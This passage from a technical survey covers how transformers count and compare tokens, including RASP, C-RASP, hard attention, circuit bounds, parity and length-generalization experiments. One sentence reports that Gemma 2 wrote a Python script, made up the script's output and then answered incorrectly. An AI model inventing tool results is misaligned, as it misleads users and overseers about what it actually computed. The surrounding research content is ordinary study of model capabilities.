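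Less regular vectors would avoid exact ties, but their averages would be very close together. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when m is at least 2d, reading a count off the histogram with a dot product gives an error of order √n on some inputs, whatever the vectors.

The model can avoid this by selecting matching tokens in the attention layer, as `selector_width` does. Yehudai and colleagues' version tags the last token instead of a BOS token, and its attention layer outputs 1/c, where c is the count. Its vectors need to be distinguishable but not perpendicular, so the width can be as small as roughly log m. However, the model then has to take the reciprocal of 1/c to recover the count, and it needs larger attention scores.

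#### What the general theorems require

Another of their theorems covers any number of layers, but it assumes limits on the size of the value matrices and on how steeply the feed-forward networks can respond to their input. Let u and v be the two most similar tokens. One sequence has N copies of u followed by one more u, and another has N copies of v followed by one u. The correct counts of u differ by N. If u and v have nearly the same vector, the network has to amplify a tiny difference into a large one, so its weights must grow.

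The theorem bounds the distance between u and v by 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1), where R is the length of the longest token vector. This restricts the vocabulary only if m is larger than 2^d, because any two vectors of length at most R are already within 2R of each other. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that requires a width d of at most 16, and language models have widths in the thousands. For them, the useful part of the result is that the amplification has to grow with N.

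The theorem about finding the highest count of any token is stronger, because it holds for weights of any size. For a model with one attention layer, the width times the number of heads times the number of bits per value must grow at least in proportion to m or n, whichever is smaller. The proof splits an input into two halves, neither of which repeats a token. The highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they do not. Distinguishing these cases at the last position requires information about which tokens are in the first half, but that position receives only one sum and one average per head from them. These sums and averages must contain enough bits to determine whether the halves share a token, for any possible second half. This argument does not extend to several layers, where the intermediate vectors at all n positions can carry information.

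#### Experiments on width

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, with vocabularies of 16 to 512. They measured error relative to the average count, since counts get smaller as the vocabulary grows. The models did well with small vocabularies and got steadily worse with larger ones, until they were no better than always guessing the average. Wider models could handle larger vocabularies before failing, as could models with more layers and heads. The paper's abstract describes a strict drop once the vocabulary size m exceeds the width d, but a gradual decline that begins at larger vocabularies in wider models is weaker evidence for a threshold at exactly d = m.

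They also tested four language models with two to four billion parameters, asking for the count as a single number with no reasoning. The errors of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 rose sharply as the lists grew from 5 to 30 items. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better, though their errors also grew. These lists contained at most eight different numbers, far fewer than any model's width, so a lack of perpendicular directions can't easily explain the errors. Each data point averages only ten lists.

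Gemma 2 failed on longer lists even when it could reason step by step. In one case, it wrote a Python script to count the 1s in a list, made up the script's output, and answered 10 instead of 11.

*Counting in Small Transformers* separates the role of the attention layer from that of the feed-forward network. Its models had one layer, bidirectional attention and no positional encodings. The researchers trained them on the histogram task, using sequences of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. They tried 14 widths and 14 numbers of hidden neurons, from 1 to 128, and trained each combination five times with each type of attention.

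They identify two strategies:

- **Comparing tokens.** Attention compares each token with all the others, and the BOS token's share of the attention reveals the count. One hidden neuron is enough, because every token's count appears in the same place.
- **Keeping an inventory.** Attention mixes all the tokens into a histogram, and the feed-forward network has one hidden neuron for each letter of the alphabet. The neuron for "l" responds only at positions that contain an "l", and passes on the share of "l"s. All the sequences have the same length, so each share corresponds to one count and the network needs no reciprocal.

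A softmax model without a BOS token reached nearly 100% accuracy only when its width and number of hidden neurons were both at least about 32, in line with the inventory strategy. This strategy may also explain how the models that Weiss and colleagues trained without a BOS token could solve the histogram task without the two-head program.

With a BOS token, softmax models also worked at widths far below 32. A construction in the paper needs a width of log₂(T + 1), rounded up, plus 2, where T is the alphabet size. For 32 letters this is 8, close to the smallest width at which the trained models succeeded. The construction gives each letter a binary code and relies on a large score gap to suppress letters with similar codes. The researchers also built a model of width 4 by hand, but it needs very precise numbers, and training never produced it.

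So the width does not have to match the vocabulary size for this task if attention can select sharply. In the experiments of Shaffy and colleagues (2026), the inputs contain only spaces and letters, and all letters share one vector, so crowding is not an issue. The weights or the margins still get worse as the inputs get longer.

Other kinds of counting may need more width. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) trained one-layer models with two heads to count loops of four connected nodes in a network. As the networks grew from 50 to 400 nodes, the width below which the models failed to fit the data rose roughly in proportion. Counting these loops is harder than counting equal tokens because each loop depends on how four nodes relate to each other.

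### Comparing two counts

To check whether a text has more "a"s than "b"s, a model needs neither count. The two shares have the same denominator, so

```
a/n > b/n    exactly when    a > b
```

where a and b are the two counts. The bracket program by Weiss and colleagues relies on this when it checks whether a running balance is negative.

Rounding can still make the comparison fail if the model stores the shares separately. With 500 "a"s and 499 "b"s, the shares are 0.5005 and 0.4995, and bfloat16 rounds both to 0.5. A single head avoids this by giving each "a" the value 1 and each "b" the value −1. Its output is then (500 − 499)/999, or about 0.001, which bfloat16 can distinguish from zero. The lengths 190 and 191 aren't a problem for this head either, because the comparison depends only on the sign of the output, and a lead of one "a" rounds to the same positive number at both lengths.

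The output gets closer to zero as the text length n grows, so a network that must give a clear yes or no has to amplify a difference of 1/n. That takes a slope of about n, while recovering the length takes about n². Layer normalization can provide the amplification by scaling a small vector up to a fixed magnitude. Chiang and Cholak use this to keep their encoder's confidence high on long strings. C-RASP, the formal language for causal transformers, includes comparisons between running counts among its basic operations.

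## How other theories of transformers treat counting

C-RASP is one of several theories of what transformers can compute, and most of them have no counterpart to the broken length program. Comparing the theories on three points helps show why: whether a position can attend to later positions, where the model gets the length n, and at which position it produces its output.

Most of these theories are about recognising languages. A language here is any set of strings, and a model recognises it if it outputs yes for every string in the set and no for every other string. Two common examples are Majority, the set of strings with more "a"s than "b"s, and Parity, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s (or an even number, in some papers).

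A yes-or-no question about a whole string needs only one answer, which the model usually gives at the last position. The running count there equals the total count, so a causal model has the length when it answers, and the proof about "ab" and "abc" does not rule this out. The remaining question is what the model can do with its counts.

### Counting and comparing in C-RASP

A C-RASP program, as Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, define it, is a list of operations. Each one produces a truth value or a whole number at every position i, counting from 1:

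| Operation | Result at position i |
|---|---|
| `Q_a(i)` | True if the token is "a" |
| `not`, `and` | Combination of truth values at i |
| `#[j ≤ i] P(j)` | Number of positions up to i where P is true |
| `+`, `-`, `min`, `max` | Combination of counts at i |
| `P(i) ? C(i) : D(i)` | C if P is true at i, otherwise D |
| `C(i) ≤ D(i)` | True if C is at most D at i |

Programs can also use constants. Only the counting operation moves information between positions, and its condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. The program accepts a string if its last operation returns true at the last position.

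The length takes one line:

```
length(i) := #[j ≤ i] 1
```

The 1 stands for a condition that is always true. On "hello" this gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the same output that RASP's length program returns under the mask. This is not a problem in C-RASP, because whether a program accepts the string depends on the last entry, which is 5.

Majority needs two counts and a comparison:

```
A(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_a(j)
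B(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_b(j)
M(i) := not (A(i) ≤ B(i))
```

On "abb", A is [1, 1, 1] and B is [0, 1, 2], so M is [T, F, F] and the program rejects the string. The T in the first position is the correct result for the prefix "a".

For balanced brackets of one type, the program also has to check the order:

```
Open(i)       := #[j ≤ i] Q_((j)
Close(i)      := #[j ≤ i] Q_)(j)
Violation(i)  := Open(i) < Close(i)
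Violations(i) := #[j ≤ i] Violation(j)
Balanced(i)   := Violations(i) = 0 and Open(i) = Close(i)
```

(`<` and `=` are abbreviations for combinations of `≤`, `not` and `and`.) The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but in the wrong order:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Close | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation | F | F | T | F |
| Violations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
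| Balanced | F | T | F | F |

The program counts violations to record that one occurred. By the last position the two bracket counts are equal again, but the violation count is still 1. The program gives the correct verdict on all four prefixes, as Weiss and colleagues' bracket checker did under the mask.

Yang and Chiang turn the same program into a small language model that allows a closing bracket only if `Close(i) < Open(i)` and allows the text to end only if `Balanced(i)` is true. The model gives an answer at every position, but each answer depends only on the text so far, so the mask doesn't hide anything relevant.

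RASP's histogram selects the tokens equal to the current one, but C-RASP has no selector for this. With a fixed alphabet, a C-RASP program can instead keep a running count for every letter and use the conditional operation to pick the current letter's count. On "hello" this gives [1, 1, 1, 2, 1], the same as the masked histogram.

### Comparing counts without recovering them

C-RASP differs from RASP mainly in assuming less about what a transformer can compute. Yang and Chiang object that RASP assumes attention that averages exactly over the selected positions, selectors that can make any comparison, and feed-forward networks that can compute any function. C-RASP needs only attention spread evenly over the tokens so far and feed-forward networks that add, compare and combine truth values. Its programs therefore compile exactly into ordinary softmax transformers with a causal mask. The translation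 uses no positional encodings and, unlike Tracr's, needs no maximum length.

Each input starts with a BOS token, so the head at position i averages over i + 1 tokens and outputs a count C(i) as C(i)/(i + 1). Many other constructions then undo the division, but Yang and Chiang keep it because dividing two counts by the same number doesn't change how they compare.

A comparison with a constant works in the same way if the BOS token carries the constant. To test for at least two "l"s, let each "l" have the value 1, the BOS token § the value −2, and every other token 0:

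```
§hello:   (1 + 1 - 2) / 6  =  0       at least two
§help:    (1 - 2) / 5      = -0.2     fewer than two
```

The feed-forward network only has to check whether the average is negative. The model can test whether the length is at least 5 in the same way, but it represents the share of ordinary tokens, which is 5/6 for a length of 5, rather than the length itself. A model that had to output the length would still need to compute a reciprocal.

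Yang and Chiang store each value together with its negative, so that the centring step in layer normalization has no effect. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* notes that a program with m variables therefore fits into a transformer of width 2m plus a constant. Other encodings might need less width.

In the other direction, Yang and Chiang also proved that C-RASP can simulate any causal transformer that has no positional encodings and stores every number in a fixed number of bits. But in such a transformer, a head that attends equally to n tokens can no longer attend to anything once n is large enough, because its weights of 1/n round to zero.

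Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, therefore relax the rounding slightly. Their transformers compute the sums in the numerator and denominator of each attention average exactly and round only the result of the division. With this change, the transformers recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs define.

The proof relies on rounding down, which never changes whether a number is negative. Suppose numbers have eight binary digits after the point, so they are multiples of 1/256. If a text of 1,000 tokens has one fewer "a" than "b", the average is about −0.001, which rounds down to −1/256 and is still negative. If the counts are equal, the average is 0, and if there is one more "a" than "b", it rounds down to 0. Testing whether the average is at least zero therefore gives the right answer at any length. However, rounding loses the length, because 1/n rounds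 to 0 for every n above 256.

C-RASP also has limits unrelated to rounding. Yang and Chiang suspect that it cannot match two types of bracket or check whether a string contains two "a"s in a row. Attention spread evenly over all the tokens so far gives no special weight to the previous token.

### A layer for each nested count

The bracket program has depth 2 because it counts violations, which themselves depend on counts, while majority has depth 1. Each level of nesting takes one transformer layer, and Yang and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be done with fewer levels.

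Their examples are strings of alternating blocks of "a"s and "b"s, starting with "a", such as "aabbba", which has three blocks. A program of depth k can recognise the strings with exactly k blocks, but no program of depth k − 1 can. Because their translation preserves depth, the same holds for the number of layers in their transformers. They also prove a hierarchy for transformers with several common positional encodings, using a different family of languages.

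The proof supposes that a program of depth k − 1 works, then removes one level of nesting at a time until the program fails. A string traces a path on a grid, going one step right for each "a" and one step up for each "b". An innermost comparison, such as "twice the number of "a"s is at most three times the number of "b"s", divides the grid along a straight line. The program has only finitely many such lines, so a large enough rectangle contains a smaller one that none of them crosses. While the path stays inside the smaller rectangle, the results of these comparisons never change, so constants can replace the comparisons and remove one level of nesting.

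This fixes the beginning and end of the string, because the path has to enter and leave the rectangle at its corners. But each step can use up only one block, so the remaining strings still differ in their number of blocks. At depth 1, the program only compares total counts, which are the same for "ab" and "ba" in the middle of the string. It therefore has to treat the two arrangements alike, although only one gives the right number of blocks.

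Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on trained causal transformers without positional encodings. The models received strings with k blocks and had to determine, after each letter, whether the string so far already had all k. This is easier than recognition because the models never see a string with too many blocks, and the theory predicts that it takes k − 2 layers. They trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 letters for each k, and an output counted as correct only if it was right at every letter:

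| Blocks | Predicted layers | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with predicted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 11 | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The match is close up to 11 blocks. With 12 blocks, ten layers should be enough, but the models reached only 62%, so being able to represent a solution did not guarantee that they would learn it.

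#### Counting in both directions

An appendix to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* adds an operation that counts from the current position to the end of the string. Together with the running count, it gives the total at every position, as long as the current token is not counted twice. For the "l"s in "hello":

| | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count up to here | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from here on | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
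| Current token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First + second − third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This extended logic still accepts or rejects a string at the last position, where it can compute totals without future tokens. Future tokens do, however, reduce the depth needed. To recognise strings with five blocks, C-RASP needs depth 5, but the extended logic needs only depth 3, because it can start from a letter in the middle and check both sides at once. In general, 2k + 1 blocks require depth 2k + 1 in C-RASP and k + 1 in the extended logic.

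### Multiplying counts

C-RASP can add counts but not multiply them. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that, apart from conditions on remainders, it can therefore express only linear conditions on the totals, such as "the "a"s and "b"s together outnumber the "c"s two to one". They also show that softmax transformers without a causal mask can compare any polynomials in the counts, for example to check whether the square of the number of "a"s is at least the number of "b"s.

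These transformers have no positional encodings, but every input ends with a marker, $. If attention is uniform over the n input tokens and the marker, the marker's weight is 1/(n + 1). RASP's length program uses the same method but marks the first token instead of the last.

Multiplication takes a second round of averaging. In "aabbb$", the first layer gives every position the share of "a"s, 2/6. The feed-forward network keeps this number at the "a"s and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives

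```
(2/6 + 2/6 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6  =  4/36
```

which is the square of the share. To compare 2² with 3, the number of "b"s, the model needs the same denominator on both sides. It multiplies the share of "b"s by the marker's share, 3/6 × 1/6 = 3/36, and finds that 4/36 is larger. Each further multiplication takes one more layer, and the model never has to recover n.

Like RASP's reverse program, this construction needs future tokens because an intermediate total must be available at every position. With a causal mask, the two "a"s in "aabbb$" would hold their running shares, 1/1 and 2/2, and the second average would be 1/3 instead of 1/9. In "bbbaa$" it would be about 0.108, so the result would depend on the order of the letters. The paper leaves open what causal transformers can do with polynomials and whether softmax transformers can still run an extension of C-RASP that includes polynomials.

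Sälzer and colleagues also trained encoders to check whether the number of "b"s is at most the kth power of the number of "a"s, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 letters, the longest in training, and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. C-RASP can express only the case k = 1, so it does not cover everything that transformers learn, although these encoders had bidirectional attention and C-RASP is a theory of causal models.

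Polynomials also make the transformers hard to analyse. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer of this kind, whether it accepts at least one string, even when the transformers have only two attention layers.

### Attention to a single position

In some theories, each head attends only to the position with the highest score and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost one. This is called unique hard attention. It cannot count, because the head passes on the vector from one position instead of an average over several. A head that attends to "l"s passes on the same vector whether there are two or two hundred.

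More layers don't change this. Without positional encodings, a model with m different tokens starts with m possible vectors. After one layer with one head, the vector at a position depends only on its previous vector and the one the head selected, if any, which leaves at most m(m + 1) possibilities. This limit grows with each layer but never depends on the length of the string, so the last position cannot hold a different vector for every possible count.

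A masked hard-attention transformer can count up to a fixed limit. To check for at least two "l"s, it uses attention at each "l" to search for an earlier "l", then attention at the last position to search for an "l" that has one before it. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) determines precisely which languages these transformers can recognize.

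A star-free language is a set of strings that one can build from single letters with union, concatenation and complement (all the strings not in a given set), without an operation for "repeat any number of times". The strings "ab", "abab", "ababab" and so on form a star-free language because they are the non-empty strings of "a"s and "b"s that do not start with "b", end with "a", or contain "aa" or "bb". The strings with an even number of "a"s and no other letters do not form a star-free language, and neither do majority or balanced brackets.

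Hard attention and C-RASP seem to have different strengths. A masked hard-attention model can check whether the previous token was an "a", so it can easily find "aa", but it cannot tell whether a long string has more "a"s than "b"s.

The theorem assumes strict masking, in which a position cannot attend to itself. If positions can attend to themselves, as in ordinary transformers, the model can no longer distinguish "a" from "aa". Softmax transformers without positional encodings have a similar problem with "aaaa", and adding a BOS token solves it. Yang and colleagues point out the similarity but leave exploring it for future work.

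Yang and colleagues also prove that hard-attention models in which some heads attend to later positions recognise no more languages than causal models, in which every head attends only to earlier ones. They add that this applies only if the model accepts or rejects the input at the last position. Future tokens matter for tasks that need an output at every position. For example, a hard-attention head without a mask can copy the last letter of "hello" to the first position, which no causal model can do.

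A model with hard attention can get information about the sequence length n only from its positional encodings. Sine and cosine waves with suitable frequencies encode whether the last position's number is even, so the model can recognise strings of even length. It still cannot compute parity, because the position of the last token does not show how many of the tokens are 1s.

Real attention heads spread their weight over many positions, but Yang and colleagues defend hard attention as a simplification because trained heads often concentrate on very few. A third version, average-hard attention, spreads the weight evenly over all positions that tie for the highest score. RASP assumes this version, which makes counting possible. It is not known whether softmax attention can always simulate average-hard attention.

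### Circuits with threshold gates

Another line of work compares transformers with circuits. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. These circuits cannot compute parity. Yang and colleagues report that Hao and colleagues (2022) proved that unmasked hard-attention transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, whatever their positional encodings.

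The larger class TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1. With these gates, counting is easy. Chiang and Cholak describe a network from 1986 that computes parity in this way. For strings of four digits, it has one gate for each possible count:

| Input | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | 1st − 2nd + 3rd − 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
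| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (odd) |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (even) |

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so circuit complexity theory uses a separate circuit for every length n, and the length is part of each circuit's design. For example, strings of five digits need a different circuit from strings of four, with a fifth gate. Each circuit gives its answer at a single output gate, which can depend on every digit.

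Because the circuit may differ for each input length n, theorists usually require uniformity, which means that one simple procedure must describe all the circuits. Otherwise, each circuit could contain an arbitrary answer for its n, even if no program could find these answers.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* points out that two earlier results on depth use transformers whose weights change with the input length n. Such a transformer can output n at every position, even under a causal mask, because n can be one of its weights. The proof with "ab" and "abc" does not apply to it, since the two strings go through different networks.

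Counting depends just as much on numerical precision. According to Yang and Chiang, the best upper bound for transformers when they wrote was Merrill and Sabharwal's (2023) theorem that log-precision transformers are in TC⁰. With log precision, the number of bits per value grows in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence length. Storing a count takes 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million, so log precision provides enough bits to store the exact length. Real models, however, use the same number formats regardless of the length of the text.

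Merrill and Sabharwal's bound can also be stated in logic, with a single formula covering all lengths. This logic can express that a condition holds at more than half of all positions, so it can express totals over the whole string. It can also express multiplication of whole numbers, which Yang and Chiang suspect C-RASP cannot do.

Earlier, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a logic that counts over the whole string but can distinguish positions only by remainders, such as odd and even. Yang and Chiang show why this logic cannot define balanced brackets. For every formula, there is some distance M such that swapping two symbols M places apart never changes whether the formula accepts the string. If M is 2, swapping the first and third symbols of "(())" gives ")(()", which is not balanced, but the formula accepts both or neither. Running counts avoid this problem because they depend on the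 order of the symbols.

### Parity

Parity lies in TC⁰, so the circuit bound does not explain why transformers have trouble with it. C-RASP, however, cannot express parity. Consider strings that consist only of 1s. If a condition is true from some position onwards, its running count at position i is eventually i minus a constant, and if it is false from some position onwards, its count eventually stops changing. Sums, differences, minimums and maximums of such counts are also eventually linear in i, so the result of comparing any two of them eventually stops changing. A C-RASP program therefore gives the same answer for all strings of 1s beyond a certain length, but their parity changes with each added 1.

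The same argument shows that C-RASP cannot recognise strings of even length. The program `length(i)` is one of its simplest, but C-RASP can use n only in linear comparisons, which cannot test whether n is even.

The best-known limit on transformers in general comes from Hahn (2020). As Chiang and Cholak explain, Hahn proved that changing one input symbol changes a transformer encoder's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With even attention, for example, flipping one digit changes the average by exactly 1/n. But flipping any digit of a string changes its parity, so on long strings the outputs for "odd" and "even" must be very close together.

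This limits the model's confidence without making a correct answer impossible. Chiang and Cholak's encoder answers correctly for strings of any length. It uses n twice, first in the positional encoding i/n and then in the averages k/n and 1/n, where k is the number of 1s. At each position, the feed-forward network combines them into

```
[max(0, k-i-1) - 2·max(0, k-i) + max(0, k-i+1)] / n
```

which is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise. Only the position whose number equals the count is now marked. Two heads in the second layer then check whether the marked position is odd or even, using a part of the positional encoding that alternates between 1 and −1.

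The method needs bidirectional attention even before the model reads out its answer at the front token. For example, "1101" contains three 1s, so position 3 has to be marked. But the third 1 is at position 4, which position 3 can't attend to under a causal mask, so the count there would be only two.

The model's confidence falls as n grows, as Hahn's result predicts. If n is even (counting the front token), the final score is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant that sets how sharply the heads distinguish odd from even positions. With c = 1, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.504 for n = 10 and 0.5000004 for n = 1,000. Layer normalization can amplify the score, which Hahn's proof does not account for.

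Kozachinskiy and Steifer use three layers, with weights and positional encodings that do not depend on the string length n. The last layer has to attend mostly to the position whose number equals the count of 1s and read whether that position is odd or even. Softmax spreads attention more thinly over longer strings, so they multiply the attention scores by a function of n that grows fast enough to compensate. An earlier layer computes this function from the positional encodings by averaging over the whole string.

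A transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity, which is the number Chiang and Cholak's encoder has. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves that one layer is never enough by counting the digits in a string that would each change the output if flipped. For parity, this count always equals the string's length n, but for a one-layer transformer, its average over all strings grows more slowly than n.

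Sälzer and colleagues attribute to Hahn the stronger claim that softmax transformers with strict causal masking cannot recognise parity. That claim cannot hold for every positional encoding, because the four-layer construction in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* recognises parity with a causal mask. Sälzer and colleagues themselves prove that unmasked transformers with average-hard attention and no positional encodings cannot recognise parity.

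### Writing out intermediate steps

A model that writes out steps before answering can attend to the entire input from the first step. It can count the input tokens at any step and then use its own output as memory.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, use this to compute parity with C-RASP operations. Their program alternately writes E (even) and O (odd) until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input, and the last letter is the answer. For "1101", which has three 1s, it writes E, O, E, O. At each step the program only has to compare two running counts and check which letter it wrote last, so it never has to test whether a number is odd.

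With enough steps, transformers can do much more. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Yang, Chiang and Angluin report that Pérez and colleagues (2021) proved that transformers with average-hard attention can solve every problem a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, if they may write a polynomial number of steps. Under standard conjectures, some of these problems, such as working out whether a logical formula without variables is true, lie outside TC⁰, so the extra steps appear to add computing power.

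These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds weights that keep working as the steps grow longer. Kraus and colleagues study this stricter requirement through C-RASP, because C-RASP has theoretical guarantees about longer inputs. They prove that C-RASP programs that write their steps with a fixed vocabulary can decide only languages in TC⁰, even if the programs can also use some information about positions. By this standard, writing out steps does not take transformers beyond TC⁰, which already contains what they can decide without steps.

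Simulating a Turing machine requires finding the latest symbol written to a given cell of the tape, and C-RASP has no general way to find the most recent of several matches. Kraus and colleagues replace the search with counting. They give each cell its own "signpost" token, which requires a vocabulary that grows with the problem, and have the model write down only changes. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the steps record these changes:

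```
0 → 1,   1 → 0,   0 → 1
```

The cell changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now contains 1. The order doesn't matter, and the model can compute the result by attending evenly to the entries for that cell. With these two additions, an extension of C-RASP can simulate any Turing machine, and the number of written tokens grows only in proportion to the machine's running time. In experiments with parity, logical formulas and permutations, transformers trained without signposts failed on longer problems, and the new format improved results.

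### The theories compared

RASP is the only one of these theories whose standard programs output the total at every position. The models constructed by Sälzer and colleagues and by Chiang and Cholak give a single answer, but they compute totals at every position as an intermediate step, so they need future tokens too.

| Theory or model | Can a position attend to later ones? | Where n comes from | Where the answer appears |
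|---|---|---|---|
| RASP | Yes | Average of a mark at position 0 | Every position |
| C-RASP | No | Running count of all tokens | Last position |
| Two-way counting logic | Yes | Counts in both directions | Last position |
| Polynomial comparisons (Sälzer and colleagues) | Yes | Share of the end marker | End marker |
| Masked hard attention | No | Positional encoding, if there is one | Last position |
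| Threshold circuits | Gates can use the whole input | Separate circuit for each n | Output gate |
| Two-layer parity encoder (Chiang and Cholak) | Yes | Encoding i/n and an averaged mark | Front token |
| Four-layer parity model (*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*) | Works either way | Encoding of the last position | Last position |
| Step-by-step C-RASP | No | Running count at the end of the input | After the written steps |

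## Which counting tasks trained transformers learn for any length

A RASP or C-RASP program for a task proves that some weights solve it. Training may still find other weights that give right answers on the training inputs but wrong ones on longer inputs. For example, a model that compares two running counts can tell which of two letters is more common in a string of any length, at least until rounding interferes, but a model that has learned a separate rule for each of the first 50 positions has no rule for position 51. Researchers therefore test for length generalization, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any in training.

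### The 2021 RASP experiments

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on their example tasks for a narrower purpose, to check whether a task needs as many layers and heads as its RASP program uses. The models were encoders, so they had no causal mask. Their vectors had 256 numbers and their feed-forward networks 512 neurons. For each size, four models trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 random sequences of up to 100 tokens. The alphabet had 100 tokens for reversing and sorting and 26 for the counting tasks. The table shows the average accuracy:

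| Task | Size of the RASP program | At that size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Sort | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Histogram, no BOS token | 1 layer, 2 heads | 99.9% | – | – | 91.9% |
| Double histogram | 2 layers, 2 heads | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
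| Sort by frequency | 3 layers, 2 heads | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 92.1% |

The best two-layer model for reverse reached 99.99%. A one-layer model has to compute its attention scores before the length is available at any position. Position 0 can still attend to the last token, because that token always has the highest index. But position 1 has to attend to the second-to-last token, and no fixed set of scores selects that token at every length. Position 1 would have to score index 1 above index 2 in a three-letter word, but below it in a four-letter word.

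The two-layer models solved the task without the 1/n program. In the model that Weiss and colleagues examined, the first head favoured the last position, as in the last-index method, while the second matched the program's `flip` selector exactly.

One-layer transformers sorted almost as well as two-layer ones. They spread their attention fairly evenly, and Weiss and colleagues think they count how often each letter of the alphabet occurs. For "hello", the counts are one "e", one "h", two "l"s and one "o", which is enough to determine that position 2 of the sorted output, counting from 0, is an "l". The RASP program can't use this shortcut because it has to work for any alphabet.

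Only the histogram model with a BOS token clearly learned the same attention pattern as its RASP program. To test whether the other programs were learnable, Weiss and colleagues trained three more models, for double histogram, sorting and sorting by frequency, with a penalty for attention that differed from the program's. All three reached at least 99% accuracy with patterns close to the intended ones. So networks of this size can run these programs, but training on the answers alone usually produced different attention patterns.

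The test sequences also had at most 100 tokens, so these experiments can't show which of the learned methods would work on 200.

### A version of RASP for learnable programs

Zhou and colleagues adapted RASP into RASP-L (for "learnable") to predict length generalization in causal models. RASP-L makes every selector causal and restricts values other than indices to 8-bit integers, so that a feed-forward network could memorize each elementwise operation as a small table. A program may compare two indices or step from an index to the next or previous one, but it may not add, subtract or halve indices. Unlike RASP, RASP-L lets attention return the maximum or minimum of the selected values as well as their average.

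The ban on index arithmetic reflects how models learn positions. Zhou and colleagues argue that position vectors that support subtraction on inputs of 20 tokens will probably not support it on inputs of 50, because no natural way to encode positions works for both.

RASP-L cannot express the reverse program's `length - indices - 1` for two reasons. Under the causal mask, no operation returns the length at every position. RASP-L also has no subtraction for indices, so the expression would fail even if the programmer supplied the length.

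The same restrictions apply to `selector_width`. Under the mask, the width of a selector that is true everywhere is the token's position, so a program could otherwise use widths to do the forbidden arithmetic. RASP-L even treats widths from two different selectors as incomparable. (Zhou and colleagues break this rule in their own program for finding the more common of two digits, which compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s. C-RASP allows such comparisons.)

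A causal model can still reverse some words without index arithmetic if it writes its answer after the input. In "hey>yeh", after writing "y", it can find "y" in the input and copy the letter before it, "e". The RASP-L library has a function for this kind of lookup. This method fails on "hello" because the letter before an "l" may be "e" or another "l".

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a causal transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs on a task if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program expresses the solution, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. They claim only that short programs predict the tasks on which transformers generalize, not that the trained weights resemble the compiled program.

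### What short programs predicted

The experiments used small decoders, mostly with six layers and one learned vector per position. During training, several examples filled each context and started at random offsets, so the models learned all the position vectors, including those beyond the length of the longest example. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Example | Longest training inputs | Result on longer inputs |
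|---|---|---|---|
| "Count" | 2 5 > 2 3 4 5 | 60 | Nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Mode | a b b c b a c b > b | 10 | Median of 50% at 60 |
| Sort | 4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12 | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | a c d b > a c d b | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Copy, two different tokens | a a b a > a a b a | Various | Failure |
| Parity | 0 0 1 1 0 > even | Various | Chance, from 5 extra tokens on |
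| Parity with written steps | a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c − d + | 40 | Perfect at 50 |

The first four tasks have short RASP-L programs. Copying with repeated tokens and parity do not, unless the model writes out suitable steps.

In the task that Zhou and colleagues call "count", the model recites the numbers in a range, such as 2 to 5. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) objects that this requires only knowing the order of the numbers and when to stop. The model doesn't have to count tokens, so success at this task is little evidence that it can find the length of "hello".

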